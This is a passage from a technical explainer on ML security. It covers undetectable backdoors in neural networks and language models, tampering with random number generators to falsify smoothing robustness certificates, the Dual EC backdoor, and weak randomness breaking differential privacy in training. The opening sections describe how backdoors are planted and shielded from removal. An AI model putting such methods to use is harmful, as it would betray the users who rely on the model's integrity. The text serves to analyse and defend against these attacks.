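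Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with only the noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process produces such a copy. The proof also assumes that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, but the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 points less accurate. If the assumption held in the experiments, anyone with enough test pictures could tell the backdoored model from the noisy copy by its accuracy. The theorem may still be correct, because it describes very wide layers, but attackers may not be able to rely on it at these sizes.

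Eggen and colleagues instead look inside a trained network for a direction that already separates two classes, and strengthen the network's response to it. The resulting backdoor survived several standard defences, but its undetectability is a conjecture.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the most general result. It covers neural networks and language models that have been obfuscated, which means using cryptography to hide how a program works. Obfuscation is still far too slow for real models. The method also requires clean models to be obfuscated, so a customer who receives an ordinary network is not at risk from it.

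### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, for example by training the network further. Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor in some cases but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a network immune to ordinary further training by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then can't change the output, so every gradient is zero. A customer would probably notice that training had no effect.

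They also proposed a variant of randomised smoothing that averages the model's outputs over the noisy copies. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, a change of length L to the input can move the average by at most

e√2 · L / σ ≈ 3.84 · L / σ

This holds for any model, including one built by an attacker. But to guarantee that a key of length 6.3 moves the output by less than 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 24. If the inputs are typically about 1 in size, this much noise would obscure them. The bound may be loose, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a longer key.

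In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out that smoothing has a further weakness, because an attacker who wants to control the answer for one input can also corrupt all the inputs around it. Their method instead queries the model at random points, where a generally accurate model is usually right. It can remove a backdoor without detecting it, which they compare to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see.

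Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, y = 2x + 1, and the attacker has corrupted the model near x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 2 and x = 3, gets 5 and 7, and extends the line to get 11 at x = 5, without using the corrupted answer. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few bad answers do no harm.

Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the two answers were 4.9 and 7.1, the result would be 11.5, so an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.5. The magnification gets much worse with more inputs. For n inputs, the basic method requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, or 15,680 times smaller for a 784-pixel picture. An improved version reduces the growth to about n^0.9, or roughly 400 for the same picture ignoring constants, but it assumes that the noise in the true answers is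 harmless.

The researchers have similar methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. All of them work only if the true answers follow a simple pattern that the defender knows in advance. The defender doesn't have to trust the model, and can check its overall accuracy with a modest number of examples. But nobody knows of a comparably simple pattern for recognising photographs or writing text, so these methods don't yet protect the models that most people use.

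## Can tampered noise falsify a robustness certificate without failing the tests?

Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input, works only if the noise has the distribution assumed in the mathematics. Dahiya and colleagues changed a few bits inside NumPy's random number generator and made an image classifier appear up to 81 times more robust on one picture than it was. The effect on most pictures was far smaller, and the subtler changes to the generator that passed NIST's randomness tests on short samples failed them on longer ones.

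### From noisy copies to a certificate

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. To limit this risk, randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the most common answer among the noisy copies. If the classifier gives that answer with probability p, no change to the picture can alter the result as long as its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) stays below the certified radius

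R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve's area to the left of the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary between two answers. If the picture lies at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), and solving for d gives the radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is valid for a boundary of any shape.

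With σ = 0.25, a probability p of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values each, so a radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 1.5 steps out of 255 to every value at once. Biased noise that raised p from 0.90 to 0.99 would nearly double the radius without making the model any more robust.

The program can only estimate p. In Dahiya and colleagues' experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and 10,000 more to count how often the classifier gave that answer. It then replaced p with a lower bound that exceeds the true value at most one time in a thousand. If this bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Even if the classifier gives the chosen answer for all 10,000 copies, the bound is 0.9993, so no picture in this setup could get a radius above 0.80.

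### Tampering with 64 bits

NumPy usually makes a Gaussian value from one 64-bit random integer. It uses the ziggurat method, which cuts the bell curve into 256 horizontal slices of equal area. Eight index bits select a slice, one sign bit selects the left or right half, and the other 55 bits, called the distribution bits, set the position between the centre and the edge of the slice.

Suppose the index bits are 11001000, or 200, the sign bit makes the number negative, and the distribution bits put it 60% of the way from the centre to the slice's edge. The edge of slice 200 is about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, so the value is −0.6 × 2.1 = −1.26. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, NumPy's default generator, to change one group of bits at a time.

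| Bits changed | What the altered generator does | −1.26 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Makes one in every β + 1 negative values positive | +1.26 |
| Index | Shifts the index bits of one in every γ + 1 values to the right, which turns slice 200 into the narrower slice 100 | −0.81 |
| Distribution | Moves every value towards the edge of its slice, more strongly for small α | −1.48 (for α = 1) |

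The sign attack gives the noise a positive average, which brightens the picture. At β = 0 the noise has no negative values, and the average colour value rises by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 at β = 4.

The index attack weakens the noise. At γ = 4, the noise's standard deviation falls by about 6%, calculated from the widths of the slices. Fewer noisy copies then cross the decision boundary, but the formula still uses σ = 0.25. For a flat boundary, the certified radius is therefore about 6% too large. The distribution attack strengthens the noise, which should usually shrink the radius.

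### What happened to 500 pictures

Dahiya and colleagues ran robustness certification on 500 CIFAR-10 test pictures using ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier trained on pictures with normal Gaussian noise. With an untampered random number generator, it classified 374 pictures correctly and 80 wrongly, and abstained on 46.

The first attack replaced the Gaussian noise altogether. Uniform noise inflated the certified radius by more than half for 35% of the pictures compared, but the model kept only 128 of its 374 correct answers, a drop that a user tracking accuracy would notice. Changing individual bits reduced accuracy less. The percentages in the table cover only pictures that received the same answer with the original and the tampered noise.

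| Attack | Correct answers that survived, out of 374 | Pictures with a radius over 1.5 times too large | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, β = 0 | 287 | 28% | 81.24 times |
| Sign, β = 1 | 341 | 22% | 36.27 times |
| Sign, β = 4 | 363 | 9% | 18.11 times |
| Index, γ = 0 | 349 | 26% | 40.70 times |
| Index, γ = 1 | 346 | 14% | 15.79 times |
| Index, γ = 4 | 369 | 7% | 6.05 times |
| Distribution, α = 1 | 361 | 4% | 2.10 times |

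The 81-fold figure comes from a single picture and the crudest sign attack. Since no radius could exceed 0.80, that picture's radius with untampered noise was at most 0.01, which certifies very little. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large and unstable. Replacing the noise directly with positive values gives the same distribution as the sign attack at β = 0, yet the largest ratio in that test was 76.

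In their abstract, Dahiya and colleagues also apply the factor of 81 to underestimates of robustness, but the published results give only the share of pictures whose radius shrank, not how much it shrank. An attacker might still want smaller radii, because a user might distrust a sound answer or use more computing time trying to confirm it.

The most covert variant, the index attack at γ = 4, changed five of the 374 correct answers. The radius changed by less than 10% for 73% of the pictures, which fits the 6% estimate for a flat boundary. For 7%, or about 30 pictures, the radius was more than 1.5 times the correct value.

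Some of these 30 may be due to chance. Suppose the classifier gives its most common answer on 52.0% of the noisy copies in one untampered run and 52.5% in another, an ordinary difference for 10,000 copies. The lower bounds are about 50.45% and 50.95%, and the radii about 0.003 and 0.006, so the second radius is about twice the first without any tampering. The paper doesn't report a comparison of two untampered runs, which would have shown how often this happens. The results for the distribution attack also contain an error. At α = 3, the largest inflation is given as 1.06 times, but 1% of the pictures are in the group between 1.5 and 2 times.

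An inflated radius doesn't prove that an attacker can fool the model within it. Dahiya and colleagues infer the danger from earlier experiments on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. In those experiments, Cohen and colleagues found a successful attack 17% of the time when they searched up to 1.5 times the untampered radius, and 53% of the time when they searched up to twice that radius. Nobody searched for attacks within the 500 tampered radii, so the number of pictures that became exploitable is unknown.

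### Counting the ones

To see whether a user could detect the tampering, Dahiya and colleagues ran SP 800-22, a set of 15 statistical tests that Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) wrote for NIST. Each test calculates a p-value, the probability that a truly random sequence would look at least as unusual as the one tested. A sequence fails if its p-value is below 0.01. An untampered generator therefore fails each test about 1% of the time, and NIST expects it to pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs.

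The simplest of the tests, the frequency test, counts the ones. The sign attack at β = 4 changes a one to a zero in every fifth negative number, or one number in ten, so it removes one of every 640 bits' worth of ones. In n bits, n/640 ones go missing. The count for an honest generator varies with a standard deviation of √n/2, so the shortfall measured in standard deviations is

(n/640) / (√n/2) = √n/320

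The test fails a sequence if its count is more than 2.58 standard deviations from the expected one.

| Bits tested | Ones missing on average | Shortfall in standard deviations | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 156 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,563 | 3.1 | 29% |
| 10,000,000 | 15,625 | 9.9 | 0% |

The experiment agrees closely with this calculation. At a million bits, 299 of 1,000 sequences passed. The index attack at γ = 4 removes the same number of ones on average, and 309 passed. (The published code for the index attack contains a slip that would erase nearly the whole integer, but these results fit the method as the text describes it.)

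Dahiya and colleagues write that NIST's tests with default parameters fail to detect their attacks. This holds for short sequences, and NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the frequency test. But at a million bits, the frequency test and two others detected every variant in the study. Certifying one image uses far more than a million bits. It takes 10,000 × 3,072, or about 31 million, Gaussian values, which require almost two billion bits.

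Stronger versions were easier to catch. The sign attack behind the 81-fold figure failed the frequency test in all 1,000 runs. So did every version of the distribution attack, partly because of a flaw in its code. The code shifts a 53-bit number left by nine places, so the top two of the 64 bits are always zero.

Checking only the sign bits detects the sign attack with less data than counting ones across all 64 bits, because the other 63 bits are normal and dilute the effect. With β = 4, about 40% of the values are negative instead of 50%. Among 1,000 values, that is a difference of more than six standard deviations.

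### Testing the finished noise

Dahiya and colleagues also tested the Gaussian values themselves. They used the Shapiro-Wilk test, which compares a sorted sample with the values expected from a bell curve. On 5,000 values from the untampered generator, the p-value was 0.203. The sign attack at β = 4 gave about 0.000002, a clear failure, but the index attack at γ = 4 gave 0.045.

This last result passes only because the researchers used NIST's threshold of 0.01, and it would fail at the 0.05 threshold common in other sciences. It also comes from a single sample, and another sample could have landed on either side of either threshold. When the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times with 100 values each, the index attack failed NIST's pass criterion. Five other tests for a bell curve also detected the attack, although the Lilliefors test needed 10,000 values per run.

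The Shapiro-Wilk test is poorly suited to detecting this attack because it measures only the shape of the distribution, not its mean or standard deviation. The index attack inflates certificates largely by making the noise too weak, which a user could detect by calculating the standard deviation of the 5,000 values. For an untampered sample of that size, the calculation is accurate to about 1%, so a shortfall of 6% would stand out. The sign attack at β = 4 would be detectable from the mean alone, which is 0.16 standard deviations instead of zero.

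Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests for a bell curve on about 100,000 values, as well as testing the raw bits. Their results support using both, because the distribution attack was the easiest attack to detect in the raw bits but the hardest to detect in the finished noise.

### A weak generator that passes and a good one that fails

PCG64 is neither cryptographically secure nor NIST-certified, although Dahiya and colleagues describe it as both. It passed NIST's tests when it had not been tampered with, but the generators that NIST approves for cryptography use hash functions or block ciphers, and PCG64 does not.

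*Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage, 2020) shows how to recover the seed of PCG64 from its outputs. PCG64 produces each output by combining the two halves of its state with XOR and rotating the result by an amount set by the state's top six bits. The attacker guesses some bits of the state, which reduces the rest of the problem to finding the nearest point in a small lattice. A wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction.

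An attacker who knows PCG64's increment, the number the generator adds to its state at each step, can recover the state from three outputs in 20 minutes of processor time. NumPy chooses the increment at random, so an attacker needs 64 outputs and up to 20,000 processor hours, or less than a day on 1,000 processors. The researchers asked PCG's designer for test sequences and sent back the correct seeds the next day.

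PCG64's predictability is a bigger threat to noise that must stay secret, such as noise added for privacy, than to smoothing certificates. The bit-level attacks work without predicting PCG64's output. Altering the output of a cryptographically secure generator in the same way would inflate the certified radius just as much, because the generator's security proof doesn't cover the altered version.

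The results for the Mersenne Twister are stranger. It failed 12 of NIST's 15 tests in every run, including the frequency test. It passed only the linear complexity test, which looks for bits that follow a simple XOR rule, and the two random excursions tests gave no result. One would expect it to pass the frequency test and fail the linear complexity test, because it produces a balanced number of ones and zeros using XOR rules. In Antunes' comparison, it failed only two tests in the much harder BigCrush collection.

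The Mersenne Twister may have failed because of how the researchers saved its output. They wrote each generator's raw output to a text file as 64-bit integers, but the Mersenne Twister produces 32-bit integers. If the program filled the other 32 places with zeros, only about a quarter of the bits in the file would be ones, and the file would fail almost any test. It could still pass the linear complexity test, because regular gaps of zeros don't make the remaining bits follow a short rule. The Mersenne Twister is unsuitable for security, so Dahiya and colleagues call its failure good news. But it is unsuitable because an observer can calculate its state, which a count of ones can't reveal.

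### Dual EC, a generator with a planted key

Dahiya and colleagues concede that control over a random number generator is a strong assumption. They cite Dual EC as a precedent, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and NIST standardised in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstruct its history in *Dual EC*.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies Q by its secret state to produce an output, and multiplies P by the same state to get the next state. Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = d · Q. They could then multiply an output by d to get the next state and predict all later outputs.

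The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic, with powers in place of multiples. This example keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 23. If Q = 5 and d = 3, then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the secret state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An attacker who knows d can cube the output, 17, and also get 14. Without d, the attacker would have to work out which power of 5 leaves 10, which is easy with 23 but infeasible at the size Dual EC used. The real generator also discards 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities.

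In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked a safer way of choosing Q and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2006, academic cryptographers showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. NIST published the standard despite these warnings.

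Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, writing that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers. In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents that appeared to confirm the backdoor, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. NIST withdrew its support in April 2014. Nobody has publicly produced the NSA's value of d, but Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the evidence strongly suggests a deliberate attack.

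Someone other than its designer can also exploit a planted generator. Juniper Networks used Dual EC in equipment for private network connections. In December 2015 it announced that its software contained unauthorised code. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, the code changed one of the generator's parameters, which allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt the connections.

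Dual EC shows that a capable attacker can get a bad generator into widely used products and keep it there for years after experts object, but it is a weaker precedent for the attacks on smoothing. Dual EC followed its published standard exactly, so comparing the software with the standard revealed nothing. Dahiya and colleagues changed NumPy's code, and anyone who compared it with the original would see the extra lines. The change would also affect every other program that drew Gaussian values from the same copy of NumPy. A scientist who averaged 10,000 values under the sign attack at β = 4 would get about 0.16 instead of a result within a few hundredths of zero.

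### What no statistical test can establish

A statistical test examines only a generator's output, so it can't show who knows the seed. If a seller encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher and keeps the key, the result passes every practical test, yet the seller can predict all of it. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass NIST's tests even with no secret seed.

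The tests can miss simple patterns too. NIST's document describes several generators for trying out the tests, and Saarinen found none of them secure. One repeatedly cubes a 512-bit number and outputs the whole result each time. The last byte of each output repeats every 16 steps, or 1,024 bytes, but the tests don't detect it. Physical generators can also have hidden patterns. According to Help Net Security's *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (2026), ETSI warns that attackers could use AI to find predictable noise from a device's sensors or power supply.

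For software, Saarinen prefers known-answer tests, which run a generator from a fixed seed and compare its output with the correct values. Such a test would have caught the attacks on NumPy very quickly. For example, the sign attack at β = 4 first changes the output at the fifth negative value, usually around the tenth value overall. But an attacker who expects the test could leave the output correct for well-known seeds, or for the first million values, and tamper only with the rest.

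An attacker can produce a false certificate without altering the generator, by choosing its seed. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer on exactly 90% of noisy copies, which makes the true radius 0.320. A typical honest run certifies about 0.307, because the method uses a cautious lower bound. If the attacker tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the best result, the certificate rises to about 0.322, slightly more than the true radius. This is possible because the method's error rate allows one run in a thousand to overstate the radius. The gain is small and requires ten million classifications per picture, but no test of the generator could reveal the attack, since the generator is working correctly.

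In NIST's document describing its tests, Rukhin and colleagues wrote that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing can't replace cryptanalysis. Saarinen argues that the document still misleads people and that NIST should withdraw it. NIST (2022) decided to revise it instead, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST had not begun a draft when it last updated the announcement in February 2025. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) has since documented errors in the text and its reference code to help with the revision.

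The revision may not help machine learning much. NIST's stated aims include clearer terminology, support for shorter sequences and better software, but not the tests for Gaussian or other non-uniform noise that Dahiya and colleagues had asked for. NIST is also revising SP 800-90A, its standard for cryptographic generators, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026). That standard covers how a generator produces random bits, but the attacks on smoothing exploit the later step in which a library turns those bits into noise.

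## What does weak randomness do to the privacy of training data?

Anyone who can reproduce the noise in a private result can subtract it, so a predictable generator can remove the protection completely. A secure generator prevents this, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still reveal the noise, and many training programs don't choose their batches the way the privacy proof requires.

### What the guarantee promises

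Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy, and δ is usually tiny, such as 0.00001. Suppose an attacker guesses from the result whether the dataset included Ana's record, and wrongly answers yes in 1% of runs without it. In runs with the record, the attacker can then correctly answer yes in at most about 2.7% of them if ε is 1, and 20% if ε is 3. If ε is 5, this limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

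The probabilities in the formula come entirely from the program's random numbers, which the attacker must not know. No generator with a finite seed strictly satisfies the definition, because the definition allows the attacker unlimited computing power, enough to try every seed. Garfinkel and Leclerc point to versions that limit the attacker's computing power. A sound privacy method with a cryptographically secure generator satisfies those versions.

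### One step of private training

A step of DP-SGD works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch, including each example independently with a small probability.
2. It computes the gradient g of each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
3. It adds up these clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights.

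Clipping limits how much one person can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. Take a model with two weights, a batch of three people, C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Person | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ben | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Chloe | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | | | (0.9, −0.6) |

Suppose the noise comes from the Mersenne Twister with seed 42. The Box-Muller transform then gives 0.404 and −1.342, as calculated earlier, and the noisy sum is (1.304, −1.942). An attacker who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, subtract it and get (0.9, −0.6), the exact clipped sum.

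The guarantee is supposed to hold even against someone who knows everyone else's records. That attacker can also subtract Ben's and Chloe's contributions, leaving Ana's clipped gradient, (0.6, 0.8). For a single unit that reads the data directly, the gradient is the input multiplied by a number, and clipping changes only the gradient's length. The attacker therefore learns that Ana's two input values are in the ratio 3 to 4. Larger networks make this harder, but Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker can often reconstruct training images from their gradients.

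Once the attacker knows the noise, no value of ε describes the remaining protection. The attacker can always tell a run with Ana from one without, so the detection rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. The formula then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is true only if δ is at least 1, and any training method satisfies the formula with a δ that large.

This example assumes that the attacker sees every noisy sum, as the standard proofs do. Someone who sees only the finished model has a harder task, because the model combines thousands of updates. But a known seed makes private training repeatable. An attacker who also had everyone else's records and the same software could train the model once with Ana's record and once without, then check which version matches the published weights.

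### The same noise twice

An attacker doesn't need the seed if the program uses the same noise twice. Suppose a hospital has 112 patients with a disease, adds noise of −3 and publishes 109. A new patient arrives, and the hospital publishes an updated count of 110, using the same noise. The difference is 1, so anyone who knows who arrived learns that this patient has the disease. With fresh noise of +2, the hospital would have published 115, and the difference of 6 would have revealed little.

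A fixed seed can easily cause this. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023) gives an example from Diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library. With the seed set to 1, a function that adds noise turned a true value of 1 into 0.6557. When the program created the function again with the same seed, it returned the same number to 16 digits. If the true value had risen to 2, the second result would have been 1.6557. Programs can avoid repeating the noise by creating one generator and passing it to every call, so that its state changes each time.

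Frozen noise does the same damage in DP-SGD, whether it comes from a compiler fault or a restored snapshot. If two steps have clipped sums S₁ and S₂ and the same noise n, subtracting one noisy sum from the other gives exactly S₁ − S₂. Over 10,000 steps, a single unknown list of numbers would hide 10,000 sums. An attacker who knew the contents of one batch could compute its clipped sum, work out n and subtract it from every other noisy sum.

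### A seed from the server's clock

Prabhu and colleagues describe a more realistic way to lose the seed. TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, uses another library, TensorFlow Privacy, to add noise to the participants' combined update. According to their survey, the seed for this noise comes from the server's clock and then changes predictably in each round. A dishonest participant receives the noisy updates and may be able to estimate when the server started. If they know this to within 10 seconds and the clock counts microseconds, the number of possible seeds is

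10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000 ≈ 2^23.3

The participant could generate the noise for each seed, find the one that fits the observed updates, and then calculate the noise for every round.

Prabhu and colleagues argue from the library's design that this attack is possible, but they don't report running it. At the speed Mächtle and colleagues reached when recovering seeds from pictures, searching ten million seeds would take about 20 seconds. Even if the attacker knew only the day, searching all 86 billion candidates would take about two days.

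The attacker should also recognise the right seed easily, because the noise it generates is correlated with the observed update. For an update of one million weights, the largest chance correlation among ten million wrong seeds would be about 0.005. The right seed would give a correlation of about 0.1 even if the noise were only a tenth of the size of the update it protected.

The attacker would then have the exact total of all participants' updates, which breaks the guarantee. Reconstructing one person's data from a total over thousands of participants would take more work and might fail.

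### Working back from known zeros

An attacker can also recover a generator's state from the published results, without guessing the seed. Garfinkel and Leclerc sketched such an attack on the US census, whose first privacy prototype used the Mersenne Twister. The Census Bureau divides each area's population into such detailed categories that most counts are zero. If an attacker knows that a count is really zero, the published number is the noise.

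In their sketch, each noise value uses 64 random bits, or two outputs of the generator. A run of 312 known zeros would therefore reveal the 624 outputs needed to work out the generator's state. The attacker could check the result by predicting the noise in the next known zero, then calculate and remove the noise in all the other counts.

Garfinkel and Leclerc didn't consider the attack immediately practical, because the attacker would first have to recover the bits that produced each noise value, and rounding the noise to whole numbers hides most of them. But rounding may not be enough protection, since enough partial outputs also reveal the Mersenne Twister's state, and the census tables contain an enormous number of zeros.

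### What the privacy libraries use

Prabhu and colleagues found that most privacy libraries generate their noise with the same fast random number generators as the rest of the training program. The table is based on their 2026 survey, except for the information on Diffprivlib.

| Library | Default source of noise | Secure alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus | PyTorch's generators | Yes, through torchcsprng |
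| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's generators, with a seed from the clock for noise on combined updates | None |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's generators, with a seed from the user | None |
| Diffprivlib | The operating system's secure generator | Already the default |
| FedML | PyTorch's Mersenne Twister | None, unless the user edits the source code |

Opacus, the privacy library for PyTorch, recommends its fast mode for development and its secure mode for the final training run. The secure mode depends on the torchcsprng extension, which its developers had not updated since 2021. TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy don't warn users that their noise is insecure.

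FedML, a library for federated learning, uses PyTorch's Mersenne Twister, which is limited to 32-bit seeds. An attacker who could test guesses against a noisy update could therefore try every seed in a few hours.

According to Holohan, who helped to write the code, Diffprivlib by default gets its noise from Python's secrets module, which uses the operating system's secure generator. If the user sets a seed, it switches to NumPy's Mersenne Twister, which is insecure, so setting a seed to make an analysis repeatable also weakens its privacy. The survey's table lists NumPy's generator as the default, but Holohan is probably right, at least for the 2023 version.

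### Why secure generators are off by default

Opacus defaults to the fast generator because secure generators are slower and private training needs a lot of noise. DP-SGD draws a new Gaussian value for every weight at every step. A model with 100 million weights that trains for 10,000 steps needs 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes of random data at eight bytes each. Garfinkel and Leclerc got about 200 megabytes a second from /dev/urandom on one of their servers. Generating the noise at that rate would take 11 hours.

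Running more processes hardly helped, because they all shared the kernel's one generator. Four processes got only 52 to 54 megabytes a second each. The Census Bureau estimated that generating its random numbers this way would take eight hours on 20 servers, which it considered too slow. It planned to run a separate generator, based on the AES cipher, on every processor core.

The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Holohan cites examples in the Rust language in which secure generators were from 50% to 200 times slower than ordinary ones. The effect on a whole training run is smaller, because generating noise is only part of the work. When Prabhu and colleagues trained a small image classifier with RNGGuard, their tool for enforcing secure random numbers, private training took 16.5% longer. That delay seems reasonable for a final model, but a developer who trains hundreds of trial versions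 has good reason to switch the secure generator off, and may forget to switch it back on.

### Noise with gaps in it

Even perfect random bits can produce noise that reveals the true value. Garfinkel and Leclerc summarise an attack, published by Ilya Mironov in 2012, that exploits the limited precision with which computers store fractions. Programs often make Laplace noise by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, taking −ln u and choosing a random sign.

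Imagine a computer that can represent only eight values of u: 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The noise can then have only these sizes:

0, 0.134, 0.288, 0.470, 0.693, 0.981, 1.386, 2.079

If the published result is 1.386, the true value could be 0. It can't be 1, because the noise would have to be 0.386, which isn't on the list. An attacker choosing between 0 and 1 therefore knows the value is 0, even though the noise looks large enough to hide the difference.

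A real computer has far more possible values of u, so the gaps are tiny. But they fall in different places for different true values, so the last few digits of a result can be enough to rule out one of those values. A better generator doesn't help, because it draws from the same incomplete set of numbers.

Mironov's remedy was to round the noisy result to a coarse grid, which removes the revealing digits. In 2021 Holohan and Braghin proposed combining several random draws into each noise value, which makes it much harder to work out which results are possible. Jin, McMurtry, Rubinstein and Ohrimenko showed in 2022 that the problem also affects Gaussian noise and models trained with DP-SGD. They also found that some whole-number noise generators take longer to produce larger values, so an attacker who can time the program can estimate the noise.

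### Batches that the proof doesn't describe

The privacy of DP-SGD also depends on how the program picks its batches. If an attacker doesn't know which steps used Ana's record, each step reveals less about Ana. Suppose a step would have a privacy loss of ε if it always included Ana's record. If it includes the record with probability q, the loss falls to

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.017. The usual proofs rely on this effect and assume Poisson sampling, in which the program decides independently, for each example and each batch, whether to include that example in that batch.

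Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling is slow for datasets that don't fit in memory, and its batches vary in size, which can force JAX or TensorFlow to recompile the program. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD also shuffled the data to make batches in practice, but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that shuffling records into fixed-size batches can protect privacy much less than Poisson sampling, because other people's records can reveal which batch contains Ana's. Suppose each batch has 100 examples and everyone except Ana contributes −1 to the sum. Every batch without Ana's record adds up to −100. If Ana contributes +1, one batch adds up to −98, and if a blank replaces her record, that batch adds up to −99. An attacker can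 look for the batch whose sum isn't −100 and measure the difference. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, so the other batches don't give this clue.

The researchers calculated ε for one pass of 10,000 steps with δ at one in a million, using a simplified form of DP-SGD.

| How the program forms batches | ε with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | Below 1.96 |
| Shuffling | Above 10.99 |
| Fixed, known order | About 11.00 |

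The factor e^ε rises from about 7 with Poisson sampling to about 60,000 with shuffling. The last row also applies if an attacker learns the shuffling seed but not the noise. That leak would hardly matter in this setting, because shuffling added almost no privacy. With more noise, the gap in ε was smaller in absolute terms but still large in proportion. At σ = 1.3, ε was below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

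Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap with a privacy audit. An audit runs the program many times, with and without a target record, while a simulated attacker guesses which dataset it used. If the attacker raises a false alarm at a rate α and misses the record at a rate β, then ε must be at least

ln((1 − β − δ)/α)

An attacker who misses half of the cases but has a false alarm rate of only 1% would show that ε is at least 3.9, which would disprove a claim that ε is 1. Auditors use cautious upper estimates of α and β to allow for chance.

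The researchers audited 101 combinations of settings from two published papers on private training and found a substantial gap in two thirds of them. One paper openly used shuffling but reported the guarantee for Poisson sampling. The other didn't mention shuffling, but its code shuffled the data with PyTorch's data loader. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | ε claimed | ε measured |
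|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These audits assumed an attacker who can choose every record's gradient, which would ruin a real model. When Annamalai and colleagues trained real image classifiers with a claimed ε of 1, they let the attacker choose only the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch. On pictures of clothing, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could choose only the target's gradient, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed value. The published guarantees therefore don't hold in the worst case, but the audits don't show that an ordinary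 attacker could learn more than the developers promised.

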